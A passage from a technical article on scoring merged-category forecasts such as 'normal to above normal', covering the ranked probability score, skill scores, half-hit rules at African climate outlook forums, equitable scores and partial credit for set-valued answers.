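"Below or above, but not normal" is also a merged answer, but the RPS gives it the same score whether it is right or wrong. Read literally, it becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5). Both cumulative probabilities are 0.5, so both squared differences are 0.25 and the score is 0.5 for every outcome. The Brier score, which sums the squared differences for all three categories, is 0.5 if the season is dry or wet and 1.5 if it is normal.

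Jupp and colleagues show this geometrically. They draw each three-category forecast as a point in a triangle whose corners are the outcomes, so that the score is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. The triangle is equilateral for the Brier score but has a right angle at "normal" for the RPS. In the RPS triangle, the forecast (0.5, 0, 0.5) is equally far from all three corners because it is the midpoint of the longest side.

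The reason, from Krüger's formula, is that this forecast's average distance from the outcome is 1 whatever the season. If the season is normal, all of the forecast's probability is one category off. If it is dry or wet, half the probability is on the correct category and half is two categories off.

The RPS is still proper. A forecaster who believes (0.5, 0, 0.5) does best by reporting it, with an expected score of 0.500 compared with 0.556 for the base rates. But that makes the reward for knowing that the season won't be normal only 0.056. A forecaster who rules out a dry season and is undecided between the other two expects 0.250 compared with 0.389, a reward of 0.139. The reward for ruling out an end category is therefore two and a half times the reward for ruling out the middle one. Under the Brier score both forecasters gain 0.167, and under the relative logarithmic score both gain 0.585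 bits.

Such beliefs do occur. Jupp and colleagues mention ensembles in which some model runs go up and others go down. None of EUROBRISA's five labels covered these forecasts, so that part of the map's colour key was grey. A language model could likewise split its belief about a date evenly between 1916 and 1961, perhaps because it had swapped two digits. Its RPS would be 11.25 whether the true year was 1916, 1961 or 1940. This is hard to defend for a factual question, since 1940 was never one of the candidates.

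### Is distance worth scoring?

Whether a score should care about near misses is a long-running dispute. The case in favour is easy to illustrate. In an example from *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022), three forecasters predict a wind farm's output in five intervals, and all of them give 60% to the middle interval, which turns out to be correct. They differ in what they do with the other 40%:

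| Where the other 40% goes | Quadratic score (higher is better) | RPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The two neighbouring intervals | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| The two outermost intervals | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| All four intervals equally | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The quadratic score, a version of the Brier score, doesn't distinguish near misses from far ones, and it rates the forecaster who spread the 40% most thinly highest. The RPS gives a better rating to the forecaster who put it near the actual outcome, which is presumably what a grid operator would want.

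The most detailed argument has been about football. Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton argued in 2012 that a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win, so forecasts should be scored with the RPS. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, credits their paper with making the RPS perhaps the most popular score for football forecasts, but argues against using the score.

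Constantinou and Fenton made up five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and explained which forecast they preferred. Of the scores they tried, only the RPS rated their preferred forecast better in all five matches. Their most contentious match ends in a home win. Forecast A gives 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, while forecast B gives 60%, 20% and 20%. They prefer A, even though B gave the home win a higher probability. One of their reasons is that a gambler might want to bet against an away win, and A gives "home win or draw" 90%, compared with 80% for B.

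That argument relies on a merged category, which the RPS scores directly because one of its two terms tests "home win or draw" against "away win". A does slightly better on the RPS, by 0.195 to 0.200, while B does better on the Brier and logarithmic scores.

Wheatcroft's main objection is that one result can't show which forecast is better. In another of the five matches, one forecast gives the home team a 100% chance, the other gives it 90%, and the home team wins. Constantinou and Fenton call the 100% forecast better. But if the true chance was 90%, the 90% forecast was perfect, and forecasting 100% in such matches will eventually prove wrong when one ends in a draw. A score should therefore be judged over many matches. In two simulation experiments, one using the made-up matches and one using probabilities from bookmakers' odds, Wheatcroft found that the logarithmic score identified the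 perfect forecasts faster than either the RPS or the Brier score.

This seems right if the aim is to find out who has the correct probabilities. The RPS and the Brier score also depend on how a forecast divides the remaining probability, but that didn't help in these experiments. However, real forecasts are all imperfect, as Wheatcroft acknowledges, and proper scores often rank two imperfect forecasts differently. The evaluator must then decide which errors matter more, and the answer may depend on how far off they are. A farmer who prepares for a normal season and gets a drought is worse off than one who prepares for a dry season and gets a normal one. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes the question as still open and recommends choosing the score to fit the purpose.

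Medical grading is a stronger case for the RPS than football. Calling a healthy eye severely diseased is a much worse error than calling it mildly diseased. Galdran trained neural networks to grade diabetic eye disease in five stages and a heart-valve disease in three. He ranked each network's test predictions by several scores, removed the worst-scoring ones step by step, and measured how quickly the remaining predictions' agreement with the true grades improved. Agreement improved faster with the RPS than with the Brier or logarithmic score. On the heart images, the summary figure was 14.76 for the RPS, 13.46 for the Brier score and 13.56 for the logarithmic score.

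However, the experiment measured agreement using a version of the kappa statistic that itself penalizes errors by the square of their distance. It therefore mostly shows that two distance-sensitive measures agree, and it can't show that distance should count.

Galdran also criticises the RPS because it can give a better score to a forecast that put less probability on the true outcome. If the middle category occurs, a forecast of (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) scores 0.18 and a forecast of (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) scores 0.205. The first gets the better, lower score because it is symmetric. Constantinou and Fenton had counted a similar preference as an advantage. In one of their matches, both forecasts give a draw 30%, and they favour the one that splits the rest evenly because it is "more indicative of a draw".

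To remove the preference for symmetry, Galdran proposed adding up the absolute differences between cumulative probabilities and then squaring the total. This version did best in the experiments, but it isn't proper. With the beliefs in the running example, and scaled to run from 0 to 1, a truthful forecaster expects a score of 0.1545, and one who claims certainty in "normal" expects 0.150. Reporting (0, 0.70, 0.30) does better still, with an expected score of 0.1275. A model trained on this score would learn to exaggerate the chance of the middle category whenever its own estimates gave both outer categories some probability. The experiments therefore ranked first a score that rewards false certainty, which is another reason not to rely on them.

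An evaluator who wants the score to reflect distance must specify the distances between categories. The RPS treats every step between neighbouring categories as the same size. Krüger's formula allows other distances, within certain mathematical limits, and the score remains proper. If all wrong categories are equally far from the truth, the result is the Brier score, apart from a constant factor. If the distances are measured in straight lines between points, the result is the energy score, which could be used for places on a flat map. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) starts with the RPS as an example of a score that uses relations between categories, and extends the idea to categories linked in a network. This would suit answers that have no natural order, such as cities within countries.

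### The skill score and its traps

An RPS of 0.375 means little by itself, so forecasters usually report the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), which compares it with the RPS of a reference forecast, usually the base rates:

RPSS = 1 − RPS / RPS of the reference

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of the base rates scores 0. With the expected scores in the running example, the truthful forecaster gets 1 − 0.375/0.422, or about 0.11. The literal "normal or above" gets 0.05, and "above" alone gets −0.66.

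An RPSS of 0.11 is respectable for a seasonal forecast. Tippett and colleagues calculated that even if a climate model were a perfect copy of the real climate, its rainfall forecasts would have an RPSS above 0.1 in few regions. The Climate Prediction Center's temperature forecasts since 1995 have averaged only slightly above zero.

With scores this low, small biases matter. Many forecasters run a model N times and report the share of runs in each category. Tippett and colleagues show that, even with a perfect model, the random error in these shares multiplies the expected RPS by 1 + 1/N. With the true probabilities in the running example, ten runs reduce the RPSS from 0.11 to 0.02, and seven or fewer make it negative. The same arithmetic applies to a language model if the evaluator estimates its probabilities by sampling independent answers and counting them, so with only a few samples, a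 model with some skill could score worse than one with none.

Merging can be the right response to this problem. Suppose the forecaster has ten runs, counts only the dry ones, and splits the remaining probability evenly between normal and above. The expected RPSS is then 0.07 instead of 0.02. The even split is slightly wrong, but it is probably closer to the truth than the noisy counts, and its expected score stays higher until there are about 345 runs. If the true probabilities were 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, merging would help only if the forecaster had just one or two runs. So a forecaster may merge two categories to gain an easy score or because the data can't separate them, and the answer is worded the same way in both cases.

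Another remedy is to fit a bell curve to the runs. Tippett and colleagues found that doing this with 24 runs can estimate the probabilities as accurately as counting 40. Jolliffe and Stephenson describe a correction, which they credit to Müller and colleagues, that weakens the reference instead by replacing its exact base rates with random samples of the same size as the ensemble.

Turning a score into a skill score can also reintroduce an incentive to hedge. In 1973 Murphy examined two skill scores based on the Brier score, one calculated for each forecast and the other for a whole collection of forecasts. Neither is proper. The first can encourage a lot of hedging, while the second generally encourages only a little and is almost strictly proper for collections of 100 or more forecasts.

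The effect can be large when an evaluator calculates the RPSS season by season and then averages. The base rates have an RPS of 0.556 in a dry or wet season but only 0.222 in a normal one, so errors in normal seasons count two and a half times as much as errors in the others. The forecaster in the running example then does best by exaggerating the chance of a normal season and reporting about 0.09, 0.63 and 0.28, which raises the expected average RPSS from 0.08 to 0.17. To avoid this, the evaluator should average the RPS over all forecasts first, then divide once by a reference that comes from other data.

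### Comparing forecasts with different numbers of categories

Like the scores in the previous section, the RPS is proper only for a fixed set of categories. Merging two neighbours removes a boundary and its squared term, so the total can only go down. If the forecaster in the running example answers only whether the season will be below normal, the expected RPS drops from 0.375 to 0.1275.

Dividing by the reference doesn't fix this. The base rates also get a better score on the easier task, 0.161 instead of 0.422, but the RPSS still rises from 0.11 to 0.21 because it is a weighted average of the skill at each boundary. The forecaster's skill is 0.21 at the boundary between below and normal, but only 0.05 at the one between normal and above. Merging normal with above removes the boundary with the lower skill. By contrast, the relative logarithmic score falls slightly after this merge, as the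 previous section showed. An evaluator who lets forecasters choose their own categories should therefore not compare those forecasters by RPSS.

The distortion is usually smaller when averaged over many forecasts, because the boundary that is hard in one season may be easy in the next. El Niño forecasts are a good test because forecasters usually give three categories (El Niño, La Niña and neutral) but could add more for strength. For 1982 to 2015, monthly forecasts from eight climate models had similar RPSS with three, five or seven categories. Going from five to seven categories lowered the RPSS for every model, but for the models combined the typical drop was only about 0.01.

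The relative logarithmic score was a better guide than the RPSS to whether the extra categories were worth having, since someone looking only at the RPSS might conclude that they weren't. For the combined models, five or seven categories had better logarithmic scores than three in the months and at the lead times that the models predicted well, especially in winter. For most of the periods in which forecasts were worse than the base rates, adding categories made the logarithmic score worse still.

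In the AI Weather Quest, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses the RPSS to rank AI forecasts made a few weeks ahead. The contest uses five equally common categories instead of three, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the RPSS of a tercile forecast, even for the same variable and week. Entrants must give a probability for every category, so they can't gain by choosing which ones to merge.

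## How have seasonal forecasters scored forecasts such as "normal to above normal"?

Regional Climate Outlook Forums have issued merged forecasts since the 1990s, so they probably have the longest official record of merged categories. At each forum, forecasters from neighbouring countries' weather services agree on a rainfall forecast for the coming season, then present it to people who work in farming, energy, water and health. In southern and eastern Africa, the forecast for most places has usually been some version of "normal to above normal" or "normal to below normal".

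### Four labels with fixed probabilities

The Southern African forum divides its map into zones and gives each zone one of four labels. A report that consultants wrote for the Southern African Development Community, SADC (2024), lists the probabilities that go with each label:

| Label | Below | Normal | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below normal | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Normal to below normal | 35% | 40% | 25% |
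| Normal to above normal | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Above normal | 25% | 35% | 40% |

"Normal to above normal" still gives a dry season a 25% chance. It is no broader than "above normal", because both labels give the normal and above-normal categories a combined 75%. The only difference is that "above normal" puts 40% on above and 35% on normal, while "normal to above normal" swaps the two. Under a proper score, the choice between them makes almost no difference. The forecaster in the running example, who believes 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45, has an expected ranked probability score of 0.388 with "above normal" and 0.395 with "normal to above normal".

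SADC's *Statement from the Twenty-Fifth Virtual Southern Africa Regional Climate Outlook Forum (SARCOF-25)* (2021) treated "normal to above-normal" as a category of its own and explained its map's colours without giving percentages. All 46 zone forecasts had merged labels. Five read "above-normal to normal", and the statement didn't explain how that differed from "normal to above-normal".

The forum has since changed its explanation. Most merged forecasts in SADC's *Statement from the Thirty-First Southern Africa Regional Climate Outlook Forum (SARCOF-31)* (2025) read "normal rainfall with increased chances of above-normal rainfall" or the equivalent for below normal, and the forecasters explain that normal has the highest probability. SADC's *Statement from the Thirty-Third Southern Africa Regional Climate Outlook Forum (SARCOF-33)* (2026), from August, returns to the old wording for most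 zones but keeps the new explanation. The text of these statements confirms the four labels and the order of the probabilities, but the exact percentages come from the consultants.

Merged labels are still the most common, making up 32 of 37 zone forecasts in September 2025 and 29 of 43 in August 2026. The lower share in 2026 makes sense because the forecasters expected a strong or very strong El Niño, which tends to make much of southern Africa dry.

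### Half-hits

The forum used to grade its forecasts as hits, half-hits, half-misses or misses. According to SADC's consultants, a forecast counted as a miss only if it was for one extreme and the other occurred. A merged forecast such as "normal to above normal" could therefore never count as a miss. Even if the season was dry, it got one of the "half" grades. The consultants concluded that this made the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

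Mason describes a stricter rule used at some of the forums. A forecast that gives normal the highest probability scores a hit if normal occurs. It scores a half-hit if the season falls in an outer category that it rated more likely than the opposite extreme. "Normal to above normal" therefore scores 1 for a normal season, 0.5 for a wet one and 0 for a dry one.

Someone who knows nothing and forecasts "normal to above normal" every year will score a hit in a third of years and a half-hit in another third. The average score is 1/3 + 1/6, or 50%. Someone who always forecasts "above normal" averages only 33.3%, because that forecast can't earn half-hits.

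Forecasters also use half-hits to score ties, and this use is harmless. If two categories tie for the highest probability, the forecast scores half a hit when either occurs. If all three tie, it scores a third of a hit whichever occurs. The table compares the rules.

| Forecast | Credit | Average with no knowledge | Expected in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above normal" | 1 for above | 0.333 | 0.450 |
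| Normal and above tied | ½ for either | 0.333 | 0.425 |
| All three tied | ⅓ for any | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| "Normal to above normal", forum rule | 1 for normal, ½ for above | 0.500 | 0.625 |

When categories tie, the forecaster splits one hit between them, so naming more categories brings no advantage. The forum rule gives a full hit for the first choice and half a hit for the second, for a total of one and a half. This is why the merged forecast scores so much better than "above normal" in the running example, even though above is the most likely category. "Above normal" has a higher expected score than the merged forecast only if a wet season is more than twice as likely as a normal one. If normal has a 30% chance, above would need more than 60%, which is rare in seasonal forecasting.

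### Correcting for chance

The usual way to allow for lucky hits is the Heidke skill score. If H is the hit rate and C is the hit rate expected by chance, then:

Heidke skill score = (H − C) / (1 − C)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than chance scores 0. With terciles and no half-hits, C, the hit rate expected by chance, is one third. East Africa's climate centre, ICPAC, uses 50% because it counts half-hits. In ICPAC's *Verification of COF 45 outlook*, which covers March to May 2017, the forecasters had 35.5 hits in 51 zones, a hit rate of 69.6%, which gives a skill of 39%. With C at one third, the skill would have been 54%. ICPAC's *Verification of COF 49 outlook* also uses 50%, so a 71% hit rate for June to September 2018 gives a skill of 42%.

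A chance rate of 50% is right if every zone has a merged label. Under the rule Mason describes, zones with a single-category label can't earn half-hits, so their chance rate is still one third. If a fifth of the zones in 2017 had such labels, the overall chance rate would be about 47% and the skill about 43%. Using 50% would then be a small error compared with ignoring half-hits.

A bigger problem is that each of these figures comes from a single season. Neighbouring zones tend to be wet or dry together, so 51 zones provide far fewer than 51 independent tests. Walker, Birch and colleagues (2019), in *Skill of dynamical and GHACOF consensus seasonal forecasts of East African rainfall*, scored the same region's forecasts from 1998 to 2015 and gave credit only when the most likely category occurred. The Heidke skill score was 0.02 for March to May and 0.11 for October to December. Part of the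 gap between 0.02 and ICPAC's 39% may be because 2017 was a good year, and part is probably because the scoring was stricter.

Half-hits can also make bad probabilities look skilful. The forecasts in Mason's fictional ten-year example, which lost the investor about 6% a year, have a ranked probability skill score just below zero. Under the forum rule, the same forecasts score 60%, from four hits and four half-hits. With chance at 50%, that would be a skill of 20%.

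Mason suggests keeping the definition of a hit and also reporting how often the most likely, second most likely and least likely categories occurred. In the fictional example, these counts are four, five and one. An evaluator can see from them that the forecasters were good at identifying the least likely category but not very good at choosing between the other two, which a single figure of 60% would not reveal.

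### Too many forecasts of normal

If forecasters respond to half-hits, they should very often make normal the most likely category. *Forecasts of "normal"* (Mason, Ferro and Landman, 2020) reports that 70–80% of African forum forecasts give normal the highest probability, and around 90% give it a probability above its base rate.

The East African record shows how little these forecasts revealed about which seasons would be normal. Walker and colleagues divided the region into grid squares and compared the likeliest category in each forecast with what happened. These are their counts for October to December, 1998–2015:

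| Likeliest category in the forecast | Above occurred | Normal occurred | Below occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 91 | 56 | 20 | 167 |
| Normal | 197 | 220 | 227 | 644 |
| Below | 8 | 25 | 57 | 90 |
| Total | 296 | 301 | 304 | 901 |

The forecasters favoured normal 71% of the time, but it occurred 33% of the time. When they favoured it, it occurred 34% of the time, so the forecast made almost no difference. For March to May they favoured normal even more often, in 81% of cases, and again it occurred in 34% of those. (The observed totals are close to a third each because Walker and colleagues set the tercile limits from the same 18 years.)

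The forum's forecasters seldom favoured an outer category, but they were quite accurate when they did, as the other two rows show. When they favoured one for October to December, it occurred 58% of the time, and the opposite extreme occurred only 11% of the time. The UK Met Office's computer model favoured an outer category far more often and was right 48% of the time, with the opposite extreme occurring in 22% of cases.

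### How often should normal be the likeliest category?

Mason and colleagues show that a good forecaster should usually favour normal less than a third of the time, even though normal occurs in a third of years. They assume that both rainfall and the forecaster's best estimate of it follow bell curves, and they measure skill by the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0 means the estimate is useless, and 1 means it is perfect.

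Suppose the correlation between forecast and observed rainfall is 0.45, and measure rainfall in standard deviations from its average. The normal category runs from −0.43 to +0.43. The forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 0.89, so the range within one standard deviation of even the best estimate is about twice as wide as the normal category. If the estimate is exactly average, normal has a 37% chance and each outer category has about 31%. If the estimate is just 0.13 above average, normal and above normal are equally likely, at about 37% each. For any higher estimate, above normal is the most likely category, even though 0.13 is well inside the normal range.

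The probability of the normal category stays close to one third in nearly every forecast because the category has limits on both sides, while the outer categories each have only one. When the estimate moves up, the normal category gains probability from below but loses some at the top, while the wet category only gains. Normal is seldom the most likely category but never the least likely, so its average probability is still one third.

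Mason and colleagues conclude that a forecaster whose correlation is below about 0.45 should favour normal in less than 10% of forecasts, which looks too low. That figure would be right if the forecaster's estimates varied as much as rainfall does. Under the paper's assumptions, they vary only 45% as much at a correlation of 0.45, so they fall near the average more often. Correcting for this raises the share to about 22%, and it drops below 10% only when the correlation is under about 0.2. The paper's argument still holds, because no level of skill takes the share much above a third, and the forums favoured normal in 70–80% of forecasts.

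The fixed probabilities make the problem worse. Under the same assumptions, a calibrated forecaster can't give normal more than a 40% chance unless the correlation is above 0.57. The Southern African forum's exact split for "normal to above normal", 25/40/35, requires a correlation of about 0.58, while its split for "above normal", 25/35/40, requires only about 0.37. The more cautious-sounding label therefore takes more skill to justify. These figures are approximate because real rainfall doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, especially in dry places.

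Rounding doesn't explain the excess either. Seasonal forecasters usually round to the nearest 5%, and when skill is low, this often leaves normal tied for the highest probability. But nearly all of these ties are 35/35/30, and such a weak lean is commonly treated as no lean. Normal can have a higher rounded probability than both outer categories only if the correlation is above about 0.43. In the Southern African labels, normal never ties with another category.

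### Why forecasters favour normal

Mason and colleagues suggest that forecasters fear the consequences of predicting one extreme and getting the other, and that the scoring may add to their caution. The evidence for an effect of scoring is circumstantial, because nobody seems to have changed the scoring at one forum and then checked whether its forecasters became bolder.

Habit is another likely cause. Walker and colleagues report that East African forecasters often start by assigning 40% to the normal category. Because users don't find 30/40/30 useful, the forecasters then choose 25/40/35 or 35/40/25, even if they have little reason to lean either way.

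This caution may be worthwhile. If a farmer plants for a wet season and gets a drought, the loss may be much greater than the gain from a correct forecast. Over the 18 years of October-to-December forecasts, the forum named the wrong extreme in only 3% of all cases, compared with 14% for the Met Office model. Walker and colleagues think this low rate could be very desirable for some users. But the forum gave less warning of the extremes. It favoured "above" in only 31% of wet cases and "below" in 19% of dry cases, compared with 48% and 42% for the model.

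But forecasters made this trade-off for every user, and their probabilities no longer showed what they believed. A forecaster who reports 15%, 40% and 45% leaves the farmer free to be cautious. If the forecaster instead reports 25%, 40% and 35% to be safe, a user who could have profited from preparing for a wet season loses the information needed to decide to do so.

### "Equal chances"

The US Climate Prediction Center marks an area "equal chances" when its forecasters see no reason to favour any tercile category. Each category then has a probability of one third. In the terms used here, this merges all three categories.

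Mason distinguishes a forecast of "equal chances" from no forecast. Forecasters who issue "equal chances" are claiming that each category is as likely as it was in the base period, and they can be wrong. If half of the seasons in "equal chances" areas turned out wet, the forecasters should have given wet a higher probability. Evaluators therefore usually include "equal chances" areas in the scoring and leave out areas with no forecast.

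When forecasters include areas where they favour no category in the score, each of those areas earns a third of a hit. This is the chance rate, so these areas contribute zero skill and bring the average closer to zero. If forecasters favour a category in a share c of areas and have a Heidke skill score of s there, their score over all areas is c × s.

For example, suppose forecasters favour a category in 40 of 100 areas and are right in 20 of them. Their Heidke skill score is 0.25 in those 40 areas and 0.10 overall. Now suppose they have a weaker lean in another 20 areas, where they expect to be right 40% of the time. If they report it, their expected score falls to 0.20 if the evaluator excludes "equal chances" areas but rises to 0.12 if those areas are included. Excluding them therefore encourages forecasters to withhold weak but real information, while including them gives forecasters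 a reason to report any lean they expect to be right more than one third of the time.

Mason recommends including these areas when comparing forecasters, because those who make more useful forecasts should get credit for them. Leaving them out may be reasonable if the question is whether to believe a forecast that does favour a category. Because the two scores measure different things, an evaluator should report both, along with the share of areas that had a forecast.

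SADC's consultants point out that the Southern African forum could not issue a forecast with no signal, because all four of its categories lean one way or the other. A forecaster with no signal still had to choose a category, and a merged one was the safest choice. The forum may therefore have issued some of its "normal to above normal" forecasts when it had no signal, but evaluators can't tell which ones.

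### Equitable scores

A score is equitable if every constant forecast earns the same expected score when outcomes follow the base rates. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, trace the term to a 1992 paper by Gandin and Murphy. Counting plain hits is equitable with terciles, because always saying "below", "normal" or "above" earns one third. The forum rule for half-hits isn't equitable, because always saying "normal to above normal" earns one half and always saying "above normal" earns one third. Setting chance at 50% doesn't fix this, because the first strategy then has a skill of 0 and the second has a skill of −33%, although neither uses any information about the coming season.

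An evaluator can give partial credit for near misses and still be equitable. One way is the Gerrity score, also from 1992. Taggart and Loveday show that it is equivalent to a set of penalties, which for terciles work out as follows:

| Forecast | Below occurs | Normal occurs | Above occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Normal | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Above | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

Each row averages 1, so no constant forecast has an advantage. A near miss is penalized less than predicting the wrong extreme, as the forums wanted. But forecasting "normal" when the season is above or below normal is penalized twice as much as forecasting "above" when the season is normal. This cancels the advantage "normal" gets from never being wrong by two categories. Barnston's equitable version of the Heidke skill score, also from 1992, has the same penalties for terciles, apart from a constant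 factor. The forums could therefore have used a fair form of partial credit from the start.

With these penalties, the forecaster in the running example should say "above", which has an expected penalty of 0.64, against 0.90 for "normal". If the forecaster had to commit to one category, "normal" would be the better choice under the ranked probability score. In general, "normal" is the best choice under the Gerrity score only if neither outer category has more than a one-third chance.

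This can push forecasters too far the other way. If the probabilities are 0.05 for below, 0.55 for normal and 0.40 for above, the best answer is still "above", although normal is more likely. The forecaster does best by naming a category whose chance has risen above its base rate, which may not be the most likely one.

The problem is worse when the base rates are unequal. Taggart and Loveday give the example of a day with a 40% chance of being dry, a 50% chance of light rain and a 10% chance of heavy rain. They score forecasts for that day with SEEPS, an equitable score that weather centres use to evaluate rainfall forecasts, including those from AI models. The forecast with the best expected score depends on the climate, which would confuse someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. It is "dry" where 30% of days are dry, "light rain" where 50% are, and "heavy rain" where 80% are, even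 though the chance of heavy rain is only 10%.

### Can a score be both equitable and proper?

No score can be both equitable and strictly proper. If the base rates are the true probabilities, reporting them must do better than any other forecast under a strictly proper score, but every forecast must do equally well under an equitable one.

Jolliffe and Stephenson had gone further and proved that no score for yes-or-no events can be both equitable and proper. Taggart and Loveday point out that this proof assumes a smooth score, one that changes gradually with the forecast probability. Without that assumption, they construct scores that are both equitable and proper, although not strictly proper.

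For a yes-or-no event, the score depends only on whether the forecast probability is above the base rate. For example, "above normal" has a base rate of one third. If the forecaster gives it more than a third and it doesn't occur, the penalty is 1/3. If the forecaster gives it a third or less and it does occur, the penalty is 2/3. There is no penalty otherwise. Someone who always gives more than a third expects a penalty of 2/3 × 1/3, and someone who always gives a third or less expects the same penalty, 1/3 × 2/3, so the score is equitable.

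The score is also proper, meaning that forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by misreporting their beliefs. A forecaster who believes that a wet season has a 45% chance expects a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 45% and 0.30 for reporting one third or less. But reporting 34% or 99% also has an expected penalty of 0.18, so the forecaster has almost no reason to report the probability accurately.

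This makes equitable scores a poor choice for probability forecasts, for which the evaluator can use a strictly proper score and compare the result with the score of the base rates. Equitable scores are more useful for forecasts in words, where the main danger is that a forecaster with no knowledge could score higher by choosing one wording over another. Even then, an evaluator who wants the likeliest category should check that the penalties favour naming it.

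### The move to objective forecasts

In guidance published in 2020, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) asked forecasters to follow a traceable, reproducible and well-documented procedure, base their forecasts primarily on computer models of the atmosphere and ocean, keep archives, and verify forecasts by established standards. Computer-based systems were already much less prone to overforecasting the normal category. According to Mason and colleagues, these systems rarely give normal the highest probability, although IRI's still gave it somewhat too much.

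SADC's consultants describe the Southern African forum's earlier consensus session as loosely structured and often influenced by power dynamics among the participants. The forecasters had to agree on a single forecast for each fixed zone, and no record remained of how the zones had been drawn. Countries often had to alter their own forecasts substantially to fit. One of the two ways of checking the result was to compare the forecast map by eye with a map of what happened, which used a different colour scheme.

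By August 2024, the forum had changed much of this. Countries now enter their forecasts into a tool that records how well their methods agree and how skilful those methods are, and the forecasters draw the zones to fit the results. New verification software calculates the Heidke skill score and the ignorance score (the logarithmic score with its sign reversed), both of which WMO guidance requires. The software can also calculate the ranked probability skill score and still offers the forum's own hits and misses as an option.

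The ignorance score removes the reward for choosing a merged label. The forecaster in the running example gains an expected 0.075 bits relative to the base rates by choosing "normal to above normal" and 0.084 by choosing "above normal", using the same measure as the earlier section on choosing categories. The full forecast of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45 would gain 0.127. Most of the loss relative to the full forecast now comes from having only four sets of probabilities to choose from.

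The four labels are the main thing the reform did not change. The consultants found that forecasters and staff weren't willing to give up the consensus process, so the forum's statements present the computer model results as a separate overview. The South Asian forum has gone further. Its 2026 monsoon outlook maps the probability of the most likely tercile category and describes computer models as underpinning the forecast (SASCOF, 2026).

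The Southern African forum now also marks some zones "high confidence", which its forecasters explain as a higher likelihood that the forecast is correct. The mark helps users, but it can't affect the score if the labels still have fixed probabilities. In August 2026, the forecasters had high confidence in a dry October to December across much of the region because of the strong El Niño. With the 2024 probabilities, that forecast still gives below-normal rainfall a 40% chance, the same as in a "below normal" zone without the mark. Even if the forecasters were certain of a dry season and right, they would score at most 0.26 bits, compared with 1.58 for a forecast of 100%.

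The forum still has no "equal chances" label, and its forecasters still sometimes treat uncertainty as a sign of normal rainfall. In the August 2026 statement, SADC advises that areas where the models show weak or mixed probabilities "may experience rainfall closer to normal". Weak probabilities mean that all three categories are about equally likely, so the chance of rainfall outside the normal category is about two in three.

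## How much credit should a merged answer get when it carries no probabilities?

The Southern African forum's labels stand for fixed probabilities, so an evaluator can score them as probability forecasts. When an AI system answers "normal or above" without giving probabilities, the evaluator has only a set of categories and, later, the category that occurred. Giving full credit to any correct set encourages systems to name every category, while giving merged answers no credit encourages them to make up detail. Most proposals give a correct set partial credit, which shrinks as the set gets larger.

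### One mark, shared equally

The simplest rule is discounted accuracy, which gives a set of k categories 1/k of a mark if it contains the outcome and nothing if it doesn't. The forecaster in the running example expects to score 0.45 for "above", 0.85/2 = 0.425 for "normal or above" and 0.333 for all three.

Under this rule, merging never raises the expected mark. If a forecaster gives the categories in a set probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the expected mark is their average, (p₁ + … + pₖ)/k. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so naming the most likely category alone always does at least as well. A merged answer does equally well only if all its categories tie for most likely. Seasonal forecasters follow the same rule when they split one hit between tied categories.

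*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives the rule from a betting game. Credal classifiers are programs that name several categories when their data can't separate them. In the game, a betting house accepts bets on single categories only and pays 1 for a correct bet. A program that answers "normal or above" can toss a coin to choose between the two. If the season isn't dry, the bet will be right half the time, whatever the relative chances of normal and above. Any uneven way of choosing would do worse if the category it chose less often kept occurring. Half a mark is therefore the most the program can guarantee itself on average for a correct pair, so the house should pay half a mark for that answer.

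The rule is flawed because, as the derivation also shows, it gives a merged answer the same mark that a random pick from it would get on average. Suppose a model can give the year of Obama's birth, 1961, but has no information about the day. "1961" merges 365 days, so it gets 1/365 of a mark. A made-up day in 1961 has the same expected mark, so the rule doesn't penalize bluffing. If one day seems even slightly likelier than the others, answering with that day gives a higher expected mark than answering "1961".

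### Paying extra for caution

Zaffalon and colleagues compare two physicians. The first always lists every possible disease, and the second names one disease at random. Both have the same average discounted accuracy, although only the first "delivers what he promises". With n diseases, the first physician scores 1/n at every visit, while the second scores 1 when the guess is right and 0 otherwise. A risk-averse evaluator prefers the first physician's steady score, as someone might prefer a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100.

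To allow for this, the evaluator converts each mark into a utility that rises less and less steeply as the mark increases. A full mark is worth 1 and no mark is worth 0, but half a mark is worth more than 0.5. Zaffalon and colleagues thought a value between 0.6 and 0.8 was reasonable for half a mark and used 0.65 in their experiments. Their fuller treatment, *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (2012), describes the result as an objective component plus one that depends on the decision-maker's aversion to risk. Later work, including *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014), uses two versions: u65, which gives a correct pair 0.65, and u80, which gives it 0.80.

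Larger sets are usually scored with a quadratic curve through the three fixed points, so a correct set of k categories earns 1.6/k − 0.6/k² under u65 and 2.2/k − 1.2/k² under u80. The table gives expected marks in the running example.

| Rule | Credit for a correct pair | "Above" | "Normal or above" | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for any correct set | 1.00 | 0.450 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
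| Discounted accuracy | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.333 |
| u65 | 0.65 | 0.450 | 0.5525 | 0.467 |
| u80 | 0.80 | 0.450 | 0.680 | 0.600 |

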